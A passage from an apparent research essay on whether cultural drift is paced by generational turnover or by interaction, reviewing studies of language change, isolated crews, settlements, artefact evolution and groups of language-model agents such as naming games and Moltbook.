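Adults can even move against the trend. French speakers can say "I will eat" as *je mangerai* or as *je vais manger*, and in Quebec the two-word form has been gaining ground for at least 150 years. In *Age grading in the Montréal French inflected future*, Wagner and Sankoff (2011) followed 60 Montrealers from 1971 to 1984. They expected each person's usage to stay the same, but about two-thirds moved back towards the older form as they aged. The community as a whole still moved towards the newer form, so younger speakers must have more than offset the change among their elders. Had the same 60 people formed a closed group, the trend might have reversed, at least for those 13 years. These speakers were flexible enough to change, but a count of the years they had lived would not have predicted the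 direction.

So meanings seem to change mainly as speakers of all ages adopt new ones, and sounds mainly as younger generations replace older ones, even within the same language and often among the same speakers. Kamath and colleagues discuss two explanations. One is that people judge one another by accent more than by more abstract features of speech, though it isn't obvious why this would stop adults from adopting an accent that others admire. The other, which comes from Sankoff, is that sounds belong to a system, so they are harder to change than single words. Someone can take up a new meaning of "article" without adjusting anything else, but someone who changes an "r" has to change it in thousands of words while speaking. There is also good evidence that people find new pronunciations hard to master after youth, although they keep learning words all their lives.

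The need to be understood has the same effect. As *Semantic Representations Are Updated Across the Lifespan Reflecting Diachronic Language Change* argues, people have to update their meanings to coordinate with others, and a 70-year-old who never learned the new meaning of "tweet" will sometimes be confused. But an old-fashioned pronunciation of "r" rarely causes confusion.

Placing values on this scale is partly guesswork. Underwood and colleagues group political opinions with pronunciation, as things that change largely as new cohorts replace old ones, and the panel surveys mostly support them. Sankoff's explanation would account for this, because someone's view of divorce is usually tied to views on religion, children and promises, so changing it alone is harder than changing what "article" means. But holding an outdated moral view can cause a great deal of trouble with other people, which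 may be why so many adults revised their views of gay rights. If adults are flexible because of social pressure to keep up, a group in which nobody is ahead would have little of that pressure.

### Words that people use often

Differences in word frequency offer a test of the interaction clock. Some words come up many times a day and others a few times a year, though the same people use them over the same centuries. If each use of a word is another chance for it to change, common words should change faster than rare ones.

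The words people use most often change slowest. *Across the Curious Parallel of Language and Species Evolution* describes a 2007 study by Mark Pagel and his team of 200 common words in 87 Indo-European languages, the family that includes English, Russian and Hindi. How often people used a word explained half of the variation in how fast languages had replaced it. Words for "two" in all these languages descend from one ancestral word, as *Darwinian perspectives on the evolution of human languages* notes, while words for "bird" have changed more often. Rácz, Passmore and colleagues found an even stronger relationship for terms for ten kinds of relative in 47 languages, in *Usage frequency and lexical class determine the evolution of kinship terms* (2019).

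These words, like the two parts of the Savannah sparrows' song, are hard to reconcile with a simple generational clock. "Two" and "bird" have passed through the same hundreds of generations of speakers, but only "two" has survived everywhere.

English verbs allow a more exact calculation. Many irregular past tenses have given way to forms in "-ed", and "burned" has become more common relative to "burnt" over the past two centuries. Erez Lieberman and colleagues followed irregular verbs over about a thousand years and reported in 2007 that the rate at which they become regular is inversely proportional to the square root of how often people use them.

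Take one verb that a speaker uses once a month and another that the same speaker uses 100 times a month. If every use carried the same chance of change, the common verb would become regular 100 times as fast. By the square-root rule it becomes regular 10 times as slowly. Suppose the rare verb lasts 500 years. Counting one speaker at a time, that is 6,000 uses. The common verb then lasts 5,000 years and six million uses, so each use of it is 1,000 times less likely to bring about the change. In general, if f is the frequency,

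rate per year ∝ 1/√f, and rate per use ∝ 1/(f × √f).

(*Across the Curious Parallel* gives the yearly rate as inversely proportional to frequency itself. With that rule, each use of the common verb would be 10,000 times less likely to change it, and the interaction clock would do even worse.)

English verbs tend to adopt the regular "-ed" past tense, but some move away from it. *Internal and External Dynamics in Language*, a study of verbs in a historical collection of English texts, found that "smell" became more regular and "quit" less so. It also found that common verbs changed less in either direction.

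The most likely reason is that each use of a word helps people remember it. Children hear "went" so often that they soon stop saying "goed", but a child may grow up without ever hearing "clove" as the past tense of "cleave", and so will say "cleaved". If so, irregular verbs disappear mostly because learners hear too few examples, and the pace depends on both how often new learners arrive and how much people talk. Adults who forget a rare form could have the same effect. A group with no new learners and excellent memories might keep even "clove" indefinitely.

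Repetition helps a new form spread and later, for the same reason, protects it from being replaced. While a group is undecided between two names for something, as the online groups naming a face were at first, each conversation gives somebody a reason to switch. Once the group has settled on a name, each conversation reminds people of it. An extra hour of talk can therefore speed up drift in a group that has just taken up a new subject and slow it in one that hasn't.

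The verb data do not show what would happen if people talked more. Lieberman and colleagues measured each verb's share of all the words in use, and those shares would stay the same if everybody talked twice as much. The comparison is between habits within one society, and it suggests that a group's everyday habits may outlast its occasional ones. People who greet each other 20 times a day will probably keep the greeting, but they may be unsure how to hold a wedding if the last one was 15 years ago. I am not very confident that this extends to values, since people can hold a conviction for decades and seldom say it aloud.

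### When a leading scientist dies

A weakness of all these records is that whatever brought in the newcomers may also have changed the culture, because nobody assigned authors or speakers to stay or leave. For example, a fashion for crime fiction attracts new crime writers and also leads established authors to try the genre.

Early, unexpected deaths are closer to an experiment, because their timing has little to do with where a field was already heading. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay et al., 2019) compared the fields of eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leading figures lived on. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the field, and people who had never worked with the scientist published more. These outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become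 highly cited.

This is stronger evidence than the novels provide that removing someone can itself cause change, at least when that person is prominent. It resembles the extreme case in Aoki and colleagues' models, in which everyone learned from one teacher and nobody else's invention could spread until the teacher died. Who leaves evidently matters a great deal, since losing one leader replaces only a tiny fraction of a field's members and would barely change a count of replacements.

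The outsiders were already scientists, with their own habits and opinions, who moved in from neighbouring areas. They resemble Mannheim's migrant more than his new generation. Their arrival required people elsewhere who had been thinking differently, which a closed group would not have.

Azoulay and his colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leader who was still there, and the leader's collaborators could also have made entry difficult through their influence over journals and grants. If so, the field needed the leader's position to become vacant, and a leader who retired completely might have had much the same effect as one who died. The result therefore doesn't show that the dead scientists had been unable to change their minds.

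## Isolated crews and settlements

The people at an Antarctic research station form a closed group for several months in winter, when nobody can arrive or leave. If their shared habits or values change in that time, the cause can't be people being replaced, which would count against the idea that generational turnover alone sets the pace of drift. A settlement is harder to interpret because its founders talk, grow older, have children and die over the same decades. Who happened to found it may also matter as much as anything that happens later.

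The table gives rough counts for two crews and two new communities. The last column uses an assumed rate of 20 conversations per person per day with other members, purely for comparison.

| Group | Newcomers | Time together | Conversations per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 people wintering in Antarctica | None | About 6 months | 3,600 |
| 6 people on a simulated flight to Mars | None | 520 days | 10,400 |
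| Early English speakers in New Zealand, 100,000 or more | Two generations of children, plus further immigrants | About 50 years | 365,000 |
| Deaf signers in Nicaragua, several hundred | New children every year | Under 20 years | Up to 146,000 |

The crews are far behind the new communities on all three counts. If a crew hardly changed, that would not show that newcomers are necessary, because more time or more talk might have been enough to change it.

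### The accent of an Antarctic winter

For *Phonetic change in an Antarctic winter* (2019), Harrington, Gubian and colleagues recorded 11 of the 26 people who spent the winter of 2018 at one British Antarctic Survey station. Eight had grown up in England and one in the United States, while the other two were native speakers of German and Icelandic. They read a list of 29 words aloud five times in September 2017, when they hardly knew one another, and did so again in Antarctica in four sessions about six weeks apart, between March and August. The researchers tracked the vowels in "food", "feud" and "flow", and the final vowel in "coffee".

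As a group, the winterers came to pronounce the vowel in "flow" slightly further forward in the mouth. The averages for the other three vowels did not clearly move, but the speakers became more alike. For example, according to Scientific American, some had started out saying the "oo" in "food" at the front of the mouth and others at the back. Those furthest from the group's average before the trip generally moved furthest towards it, with correlations of −0.65 to −0.84 for the four vowels. Part of this may be chance, since someone who happened to sound unusual in the first recording would probably sound more ordinary in the next.

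The changes were also tiny. Harrington told ZME Science that they were too subtle to hear.

To see whether talk alone could produce such changes, Harrington and colleagues built a model with 11 agents, one for each winterer. Each agent started with up to five examples of every word from that person's first recordings. In each interaction, one agent picked a word at random and pronounced it much like its stored examples. Another agent heard it and, if the vowel sounded more like the intended one than like any other, stored it and deleted its least typical example of that word. The model included nothing about friendship, prestige or a wish to fit in. After 5,000 interactions, the vowels were only fluctuating around an average.

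The model was fairly good at predicting which winterers' pronunciation would shift, and in which direction, but it greatly overestimated how far the group's vowels in "food" and "feud" would shift. This is surprising because the model simulated so few interactions. Its 5,000 interactions were spread over 11 agents and 28 words (the researchers discarded one), so each agent heard each word about 16 times. People who eat together could easily hear "food" that often in a day or two, so the winterers must have had far more interactions than the agents, yet their pronunciation changed less.

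Harrington and colleagues point out that the number of interactions in the model has no predictable link to time spent in Antarctica, and they suggest that the model may show what a much longer isolation would do. Memory could explain the difference. Each word an agent hears replaces one of only five examples, while an adult has heard "food" many thousands of times before going to Antarctica. Like the simulated agents whose urns filled up, adults may still change with every conversation, but by a very small amount. If so, the same amount of change would take more interactions in people with long memories.

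The evidence has other weaknesses. Two unusual speakers, the American and the native German speaker, strongly influenced the results, and the German speaker may simply have been improving her English. The researchers also don't know whether the 11 talked to one another more than to the other 15 winterers.

The researchers made no recordings after the winterers came home, so it isn't known whether the changes lasted. Harrington told ZME Science that the accent would become more stable if the winterers had children, as the *Mayflower* settlers did in America. The study didn't test this, but it is plausible. Adults might start a change by talking to each other, and children who had never heard another accent would then keep it going.

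### Values in confinement

Sandal and Bye (2015), in *Value diversity and crew relationships during a simulated space flight to Mars*, followed the six crew members of Mars-500, who lived in confinement for 520 days. Every month the crew completed a questionnaire about their personal values, the broad goals that guide what people do. Over the mission they came to care less about tradition, stimulation (novelty and excitement) and benevolence (the welfare of people one sees often), and more about self-direction (independent thought and action).

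The researchers had already studied a shorter simulation. As Sandal, Bye and van de Vijver (2011), in *Personal values and crew compatibility*, explain, the questionnaire doesn't ask people directly what they value. It describes 21 people, such as a man who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and asks how much each one is like the respondent. Four crews have now answered versions of it regularly:

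| Crew | Length of stay | Became more important | Became less important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars-105 (6 people) | 105 days | Nothing clearly | Achievement, benevolence, universalism |
| Mars-500 (6) | 520 days | Self-direction | Tradition, benevolence, stimulation |
| Chinese isolation experiment (4) | 180 days | Benevolence | Power, universalism |
| International Space Station (12) | 4 to 6 months | Power | Benevolence |

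(Universalism is concern for all people and for nature, and power covers status and control over others.)

None of these changes can be due to replacement. But the crews were so small that one person's bad month could noticeably move an average, and the results are not entirely consistent. Sandal's earlier conference paper on Mars-500, *"Groupthink" on a mission to MARS*, reported declines in achievement and tradition and a crew who increasingly saw themselves as alike, whereas the later paper concluded that they had become less cohesive. Reports also conflict on self-direction in the shorter simulation. Sandal, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Personal values and crew dynamics during long duration space missions*, report that it rose, but the original paper reported a decline that was not significant.

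The most consistent result is the decline in benevolence, which occurred in three of the four crews. In the Chinese crew, benevolence was higher in the last phase than in the first. Ma, Sandal and colleagues (2019), in *Personal value diversity in confinement and isolation*, suggest that people may adjust their values to cope with living in a small group. Some crews may cope by looking after one another and others by keeping their distance. If so, the number of days together would not be enough to predict whether a crew's benevolence would rise or fall.

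Some changes were responses to particular events. Two men in the 105-day crew disliked the food and lost a lot of weight, so the organisers gave them a different diet after 45 days. Pleasure became more important to the men who had trouble with the food, while others resented the special treatment. Benevolence fell in the last 35 days, after mission control had given the crew more responsibility and begun to delay messages by 20 minutes each way. Mood may also have affected the answers. Several of the Mars-500 crew reported low spirits and little energy in the last quarter of the mission, and a tired person may well report being less like someone who loves excitement.

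The evidence on whether such changes last is mixed. *Personal values among crew members during long-duration space missions* (Sandal and Smith, 2024) found that space station crews had much the same values after their missions as before, despite changes in between. This fits the settled dispositions model from the panel surveys. But *A systematic review of personal values research* (Smith, Sandal and colleagues) covered 16 studies of people in isolated and extreme environments, and the findings included changes in values from before a mission to after it. A closed crew's values may therefore change permanently, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they shift during a mission.

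If crew members copied one another's values, months of close contact should have made them more alike, but the evidence that it did is mixed. In the early paper on Mars-500, the crew saw themselves as more alike, whereas the 105-day crew, if anything, increasingly saw themselves as different from one another. The 105-day crew also formed three subgroups of two, partly along lines of shared values. In *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*, researchers used wearable sensors to track who was near whom during a ten-month Antarctic winter. Subgroups formed there too, and people became more suspicious despite living so close together.

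Talk may affect vowels and values differently because people copy vowels without noticing. If a man sees that a colleague never cleans up, he may resent the colleague instead of copying him. The interaction clock would still matter for values in such a group, but more talk might divide the members instead of moving them all in one direction.

### A new dialect in two generations

New Zealand English began with immigrants who arrived from Britain and Ireland in waves from the mid-nineteenth century. They spoke many regional dialects, and over the next two generations much of that variation disappeared. The linguist Peter Trudgill argues that this happened entirely through accommodation, in which people come to speak more like those they talk to, and that imitation among children was especially important. On his account, the result depended on how common each pronunciation was and how often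 people talked to each other, and didn't require anyone to admire a particular accent or want to sound like a New Zealander.

If he is right, the founders strongly influenced the accent. No town in Britain had the same mixture of dialects as the first settlers, so New Zealand would have sounded different from all of them on the first day, before any drift.

In 2009 the physicists Gareth Baxter, Richard Blythe and Alan McKane and the linguist William Croft tested whether accommodation could have worked quickly enough. Blythe (2011), in *Neutral evolution*, explains the type of model they used, which is a version of the one that treats a speaker's memory as a stock of utterances. In a simple form it works like this:

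1. Each speaker remembers a fixed number of utterances of, say, the vowel in "trap". Each remembered utterance has one of the competing pronunciations.
2. Two speakers meet. Each picks one remembered utterance at random and pronounces the vowel in the same way.
3. Each stores a copy of what he or she has just said, which replaces a randomly chosen older memory.
4. With a certain probability, each speaker also stores a copy of what the other said, which replaces another old memory.
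5. Two more speakers meet, and the process repeats.

This is random copying, because speakers don't prefer one pronunciation over another. To represent Trudgill's theory, the probability in step 4 must also be the same in both directions, so that the two speakers influence each other equally.

In the model, a pronunciation's chance of taking over equals its initial share of utterances, so a vowel used in 70 per cent of the founders' utterances has a 70 per cent chance. Trudgill had estimated those shares for several features of the accent, and in two cases the minority pronunciation won. That made the actual outcome about a tenth as likely as the most likely one, in which every majority pronunciation wins. But the many outcomes less likely than the actual one have a combined probability of 74 per cent, so New Zealand English is an unremarkable result for random copying.

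The speed is much harder to explain. *Language change in a multiple group society* (2013) reports that the number of interactions it takes until only one variant is left grows with the square of the number of speakers. A community with ten times as many people also has about ten times as many interactions a day, so the number of years grows only in proportion to its size. Who talks to whom makes no difference as long as influence is equal in both directions, which Blythe calls surprising. The speed also depends on how long speakers remember an utterance, which experiments on infants suggest is more than two days.

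As a rough calculation, suppose each speaker remembers only one utterance and replaces it with someone else's every two days. A group of 100, evenly split between two greetings, needed about 69 rounds of copying to become unanimous, so 100,000 people would need about 69,000. At two days per round, that is 380 years, whereas the real dialect took about 50. To finish in 50 years, each speaker would have to adopt someone else's pronunciation about every six hours. Longer memories would slow the process further, because each new utterance would replace only a small part of what the speaker remembered.

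Blythe concludes that random copying alone probably did not produce the dialect, though he says the right figure for memory is very uncertain.

The same simple version of the model predicts change that is too fast for the Antarctic crew. If 26 people evenly split between two pronunciations each replaced theirs every two days, they would all agree after about five weeks. The crew wintered together for much longer than that, and their pronunciation shifted too little for anyone to hear. Giving the speakers longer memories would make the model fit the crew better but fit New Zealand even worse. So no single rate of change per conversation fits both cases, at least if everybody copies at random.

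This may be because the winterers were adults, while much of the copying in New Zealand was between children. If children change more with each conversation than adults do, a community that keeps having children will change faster than a crew that talks the same amount. This would combine the interaction clock with the generational one, because new members would determine how much each conversation changes the community's speech. That may not be enough of an explanation, though, because young children in the model would still have to forget a pronunciation every few hours.

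Conformity could also speed up the process, since the majority pronunciation would win sooner if speakers favoured whichever was more common. But such rules generally fit the New Zealand evidence worse than random copying does, and they would have given a minority pronunciation little chance of winning. Some speakers may also have been much more influential than others. A town where everybody copies the same few people behaves more like a small group than a large one. Harrington and colleagues likewise think that social factors may play a part in accents from very early on, and that hearing other people talk may not be enough.

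### Children who changed a sign language

In New Zealand, children learned a language while their elders were still adjusting to one another, so it is difficult to tell how much each group contributed. The two contributions are easier to separate in Nicaraguan Sign Language. Most deaf children in Nicaragua had little contact with one another until the late 1970s, when many began to attend a new school in Managua. They brought gestures they had used with their families and, by using them together, developed a shared sign language. Younger children then joined every year and learned it from the older ones.

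In 2001 Ann Senghas and Marie Coppola published a study of how the grammar's use of space had changed. A signer can make the signs for "see" and "pay" towards the same side of the body to show that the man who was seen is also the man who was paid. Signers who had joined in later years as young children did this more consistently than those who had joined earlier. Successive groups of learners had made the grammar more systematic in under two decades, and Senghas and Coppola concluded that the changes came from children aged ten or younger.

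The earlier arrivals had spent more years with the language and had more conversations in it, so they should have been ahead if either had set the pace. They also kept meeting the younger signers, which gave them plenty of chances to pick up the new grammar. At least for grammar, this is the strongest support for the generational clock in any of these communities.

But the younger children joined the older signers rather than replacing them. New learners therefore seem to have been enough to drive the change without any deaths, which the great tit experiment could not show. The learners had to be young, since people who joined the community at a later age did not drive the change, so a count of newcomers that ignored their age would be misleading.

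This pace is also unusual, because the first signers had no established grammar to pass on and their successors had a great deal to add. Once a language has a regular way of showing who did what, the next class of children has less reason to change it. Similarly, much of the early change in New Zealand consisted of sorting out the mixture of dialects that the settlers had brought.

### From one year to a thousand

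The archaeological record suggests that multiplying the small change in a crew's habits over one winter by a thousand would greatly overestimate the change over a thousand years.

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, collected 573 measurements of how fast artefacts changed in size, including arrowheads, cooking pots, clay pipes and houses. He expressed each as a rate in darwins, a unit that biologists use for changes in animal bodies:

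rate = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) ÷ time in millions of years,

where x₁ and x₂ are the average size at the start and at the end. The logarithms make the rate depend on proportional change, so an arrowhead that grows from 20 to 22 mm counts the same as a house that grows from 20 to 22 metres.

The longer the interval between two measurements, the slower the change appeared. Perreault's fitted line has a slope of −0.599 on logarithmic scales, which means that

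rate ∝ interval^(−0.599), and total change ∝ interval^(0.401).

The typical rate was 21,989 darwins over one year and about 349 over a thousand years. The other rows below follow from the same line.

| Interval | Typical total change in size | How far the one-year rate would overstate it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2% | – |
| 10 years | 5.7% | 4 times |
| 100 years | 15% | 16 times |
| 1,000 years | 42% | 63 times |

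The last column compares changes on a logarithmic scale, and in ordinary units the error is far larger. A 30 mm arrowhead that grew by 42 per cent would be about 43 mm long, but if it grew by 2.2 per cent every year for a thousand years, it would be long enough to circle the Earth twice.

If change in a crew's habits slowed as it did in these artefacts, the habits would change about 16 times as much in a thousand years as in the first year, rather than the thousand times that a constant rate would give. A rate measured over one year would therefore overstate the change over a thousand years by a factor of 63, and a rate measured over the 520 days of Mars-500 would overstate it by a factor of about 50.

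Perreault gives two main reasons why rates fall. First, changes in opposite directions partly cancel out over a long interval. If pots get thicker for fifty years and then thinner again, the average rate over the century is close to zero, even though the potters kept changing what they did. Second, practical limits restrict change, since an arrowhead can only get so large before it stops working.

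The slope gives some idea of how these effects combine. If artefacts changed steadily in one direction, a thousand years would bring a thousand times the change of one year. If they wandered up and down at random, the typical distance from the start would grow with the square root of time, which gives 32 times. The fitted line gives 16, so the artefacts stayed somewhat closer to their starting point than a random wanderer would. (Errors in measurement may contribute, because they look like change and matter most over short intervals.)

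Perreault also notes that archaeologists may miss the most rapid changes. When one style of pot suddenly replaces another, they often cannot tell whether the local potters changed their habits or different people moved in. He therefore used only cases where the same population seemed to have stayed in place, which may have excluded sudden changes.

In his comparison with animals, artefacts changed faster than animal bodies over the same interval, even when he measured both per generation and counted a human generation as 20 years. Some of the cultural changes took much less than 20 years, so culture can change before a generation has passed. But even in five years some potters die and others take up the craft, and established potters can also learn from one another. These figures don't show how much each process contributed.

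The contrast with animals may be weaker for modern culture. In 2020 Ben Lambert and colleagues found that pop songs, novels, medical papers and cars changed no faster than some animal populations. About a quarter of the traits they studied tended to return to a mean.

Extending a short-term rate is especially risky for traits of this kind. Suppose that each year chance moves a group's habit by about one unit, but the habit also moves a tenth of the way back towards its usual position. Its typical distance from that position gets most of the way to about 2.3 units within ten years, then levels off. Multiplying the first year's change by a thousand to estimate the distance after a thousand years would overstate it by a factor of more than 400.

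Neither study measured norms, and Perreault says it is unclear how far his findings apply to them. His artefacts also came from communities where people died, children grew up and the outside world kept changing. None of this would be true of a crew that stayed closed for a thousand years, so its culture might slow down even more than the artefacts did.

However, a group that stayed away might lose whatever usually returns people to their earlier values. The astronauts' values were much the same after their missions as before, but nobody knows whether this was because their dispositions were settled or because they had returned to their families and ordinary routines. If returning was the reason, values that shifted during the mission might have stayed changed in a crew that never went back.

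## Groups of language-model agents

Groups of language-model agents need not disband, as the crews of Mars-500 and the Antarctic stations did within two years, or have children, as the settlements did. A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. An agent is a running copy of a language model that has its own instructions and can act, for example by posting on a forum. Agents write much faster than people, their owners can copy them, and none has to be replaced because of age. No other existing population has all these features, which emulated minds would share.

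Groups of language-model agents are still a weak stand-in for emulated people. A model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and these usually stay fixed while an agent is in use. Anything an agent picks up from a conversation must be stored in its context, the limited stretch of text it processes before each reply, or in a memory file that feeds into that text. Such an agent lacks the full plasticity that Zanichelli and colleagues require of an emulation. Many agents also run on the same model, so a thousand of them may be more like one person answering a thousand times than a thousand different people.

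### Agreeing on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents play a naming game much like the one people had played online. Each group had 24 agents, all running on the same model. Two agents at a time each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's instructions listed its last five interactions but did not mention that it belonged to a group.

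With three of the four models, the whole group agreed on a letter by about the fifteenth round, while the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly as groups of 24, whereas under random copying the number of rounds would grow in proportion to group size. The agents were not copying at random. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, an agent that had matched its first partner almost always repeated its letter, and one that had failed to match switched 97 per cent of the time.

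Once a group agreed, further rounds usually changed nothing. Ashery and colleagues started some groups in full agreement and had them keep playing, and with three of the models the letter stayed the same. This is because an agent whose last five exchanges all used M gets almost the same input text in round 90 as in round 20, and its weights haven't changed. The colour rankings of Mohan and Biro's students also mostly stayed the same as interactions continued.

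The experiment also bears on divergence between groups. Neither letter is better, so two separate groups should end up with different letters about half the time. The third column below gives the expected rate for each model, calculated from how its 40 runs ended. The last two columns give the number of "committed" agents, which always played the other letter, needed to overturn an agreement.

| Model | Runs that ended on M | Chance that two separate groups differ | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
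|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 36 of 40 | 18% | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 | 40 of 40 | 0% | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 of 40 | 0% | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 46% | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Single agents with empty memories showed no clear preference between the letters. The bias appeared only once they had mixed experiences to respond to. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 per cent of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Without a bias, the two rates would have been equal. Small asymmetries like this add up over repeated exchanges until the whole group plays M.

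So a lot of interaction can change both groups without making them diverge much, at least when their members are all copies with the same hidden leanings. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed how its group would change.

Committed agents, who ignored what everyone else did, could overturn a settled convention. More talk among the other agents would probably not have done so. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough. Among the models, the share of committed agents needed ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent.

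These figures also suggest what would happen if agents lost their memories. A single agent in a settled group would pick the wrong letter about half the time, fail to match, and quickly switch to the group's letter. If the whole group lost its memory, it would have to settle on a letter again, and whether its custom changed would depend on how much that custom had owed to chance. A group running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would end up with a different letter about 46 per cent of the time, but a Llama 3 group would almost certainly return to M. The second set of replacement reef fish likewise chose the same sites as the first.

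### Texts passed along a chain

Ashery's groups kept the same members, but in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) replaced the only member at every step. Depending on the task, each agent rephrased the text it received, took inspiration from it or continued it, then passed the result to a new agent that had seen nothing else. The researchers ran five chains of 50 steps for every combination of six models, three tasks and 20 starting texts.

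They measured each text's length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), and then fitted a line for each property:

value after 50 steps = I + s × starting value.

If s lies between −1 and 1, running the chain again and again brings the value towards a fixed point,

end point = I / (1 − s).

If I is 400 characters and s is 0.2, the end point is 500 characters. A text of 1,000 characters would shrink to 600 after 50 steps and 520 after 100, while a text of 100 characters would grow to 420 and then 484. The pull toward the end point is stronger when s is closer to zero.

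Perez and colleagues found such an end point for every combination of model, task and property. The pull was strongest for toxicity, which fell to almost nothing within a few steps. It was also stronger when the task left more freedom, so continuing a text led to a more predictable result than rephrasing it. A freer task leaves more room for the model's own tendencies, whereas an agent that has to preserve a text's meaning also preserves much of its character.

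The change slowed as the texts approached their end point, because each newcomer had exactly the same dispositions as the one before it, whereas each new generation of novelists differs from the last. Fifty complete turnovers therefore produced less than ten times as much change as five, so the number of replacements did not set the pace.

However, the end points are only averages of four fairly simple measures. A chain that keeps taking inspiration could keep producing new plots indefinitely while their length and tone stayed the same, and none of the measures would show it. The levelling off is therefore well supported for tone and style but less so for content.

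### Contact without influence on Moltbook

Since early 2026 researchers have also been able to watch agents outside the laboratory on Moltbook, a forum much like Reddit where only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. People set up the agents, which run on various models, and write their instructions. The site has thousands of sub-forums.

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied the forum's first weeks. For each agent with at least ten posts, they compared the average content of the earlier half of its posts with that of the later half. Most agents changed only modestly and in different directions, with no general movement towards the forum's average.

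The most active agents changed least, but this is weaker evidence against the interaction clock than it looks, because part of the effect is probably statistical. An average of 500 posts is steadier than an average of five, even if the agents are equally changeable. Two other tests are more convincing. If votes influenced agents, their next posts should resemble their popular posts more than their unpopular ones, but the difference was no larger than when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. And after agents commented on a post, their writing was no closer to it than to a post from the same day that they had not commented on.

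New phrases appeared on the forum every day and old ones disappeared, but the average content of a day's posts settled early and hardly changed after that. The culture could therefore appear to be changing quickly or not at all, depending on which was measured. In the terms of the panel surveys, the agents seem to have settled dispositions, with a baseline that presumably comes from the model and the instructions.

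Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, reached a similar view by studying word meanings. They represented each word by the words that tend to occur near it and measured how far this representation moved from week to week. Over eight weeks, words on Moltbook moved about twice as far per week as words on Reddit. On Reddit, a word that moved a lot in one week tended to move a lot in the next (a correlation of 0.31). On Moltbook the correlation was about 0.17, which could be due to chance. Lin and colleagues suggest that human conventions build on earlier ones, while agents produce each post afresh from fixed weights.

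The suggestion is plausible, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. Reddit is an old community, so the researchers also examined a new human forum, r/vibecoding, in its first eight weeks. Its correlation was statistically significant but only 0.08, lower than Moltbook's, and rose to 0.22 by the fifteenth week. Much of the gap between Moltbook and Reddit may therefore be due to Moltbook being new. The measure also records how far words move but not in which direction, so it can't show directly whether meanings drift away from their starting point or wander around it.

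A longer study, *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), found that Moltbook's sub-forums did grow apart. It used 100 days of records from about 179,000 agents and examined 42 sub-forums closely. Of the 861 possible pairs, 816 showed a trend towards more distinct vocabularies. Posts within the same sub-forum became significantly more alike in 12 sub-forums and significantly less alike in eight.

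Li, Han and colleagues conclude that the sub-forums acquired their character by attracting and keeping suitable agents, without the agents having to adapt. Newcomers already resembled the sub-forum they joined more than a randomly chosen one (0.47 against 0.34 on a similarity scale), and agents whose posts were typical of their sub-forum stayed slightly longer (3.7 weeks against 3.4). In the sub-forums that had enough agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks, these agents generally became no more alike, even where the sub-forum as a whole converged.

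This is an unusual generational clock, because the newcomers fit in before they arrive. Some of that fit may come from subject matter, since an agent's first post in a cybersecurity forum will probably be about cybersecurity, whatever its usual style. The researchers found that agents' public descriptions explained little of the match, but a description is a poor guide to what an agent will write for a particular forum.

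Sub-forums with more turnover also converged less. Newcomers can change a group while making it more mixed, so this doesn't count against the generational clock. The result differs from Lipowska and Lipowski's simulations, probably because their newcomers were blank, whereas agents arrive on Moltbook with instructions that the forum may leave unchanged.

How much these agents remember is uncertain. Li, Li and Zhou list Moltbook as a platform whose agents have memory, while Li, Han and colleagues write that the agents do not seem to have any explicit record of their own past. If they have none, it is unsurprising that contact had no lasting effect on them, and we can infer little from the result about minds that can learn. The forum's text can still transmit culture. Lin and colleagues report that the word "crustafarian", for followers of a religion that agents founded on the site, spread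 to more than 80 sub-forums. An agent can pick up such a word from a thread and pass it on without remembering it afterwards.

### Values after repeated conversations

A fairer test gives the agents a memory that builds up. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created 1,238 personas from World Values Survey respondents, using details such as age, country and religion. They placed each persona on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. Pairs from different cultures then discussed subjects such as the retirement age or limits on water for farmers. After each conversation, the program stored a summary, including any change of stance, and included it in all the persona's later conversations.

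Each persona had about six conversations. Another language model then judged which values it had expressed:

| Model | Did not clearly express the assigned values in the first two conversations | Drifted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 68% | 6.4% |

The low drift resembles what the panel surveys found in people. But Atif and colleagues don't claim that their conversations correspond to any length of human life, and six conversations is very few. The test also probably misses some change, because it compares the first two conversations with the whole history, which includes those two.

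Most of the change in the personas' values came at the start, and much of it was in the same direction. Ten per cent of the personas were assigned traditional and survival values, but in the final assessment 18 per cent held them for GPT-4o and nearly 40 per cent for the other two models. The models seem to tend toward these values, as they did toward the letter M. If so, two groups that began with different mixtures of values might become more alike without ever meeting.

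Agents can also move towards an argument without changing sides. *Beyond Preset Identities* (2026) describes interviews in which eight GPT-4o agents with an environmental stance moved one point towards an economic argument but stayed on the environmental side of the scale. Six conversations are too few to show whether a long run of such concessions would add up to a change of values or whether each would fade before the next.

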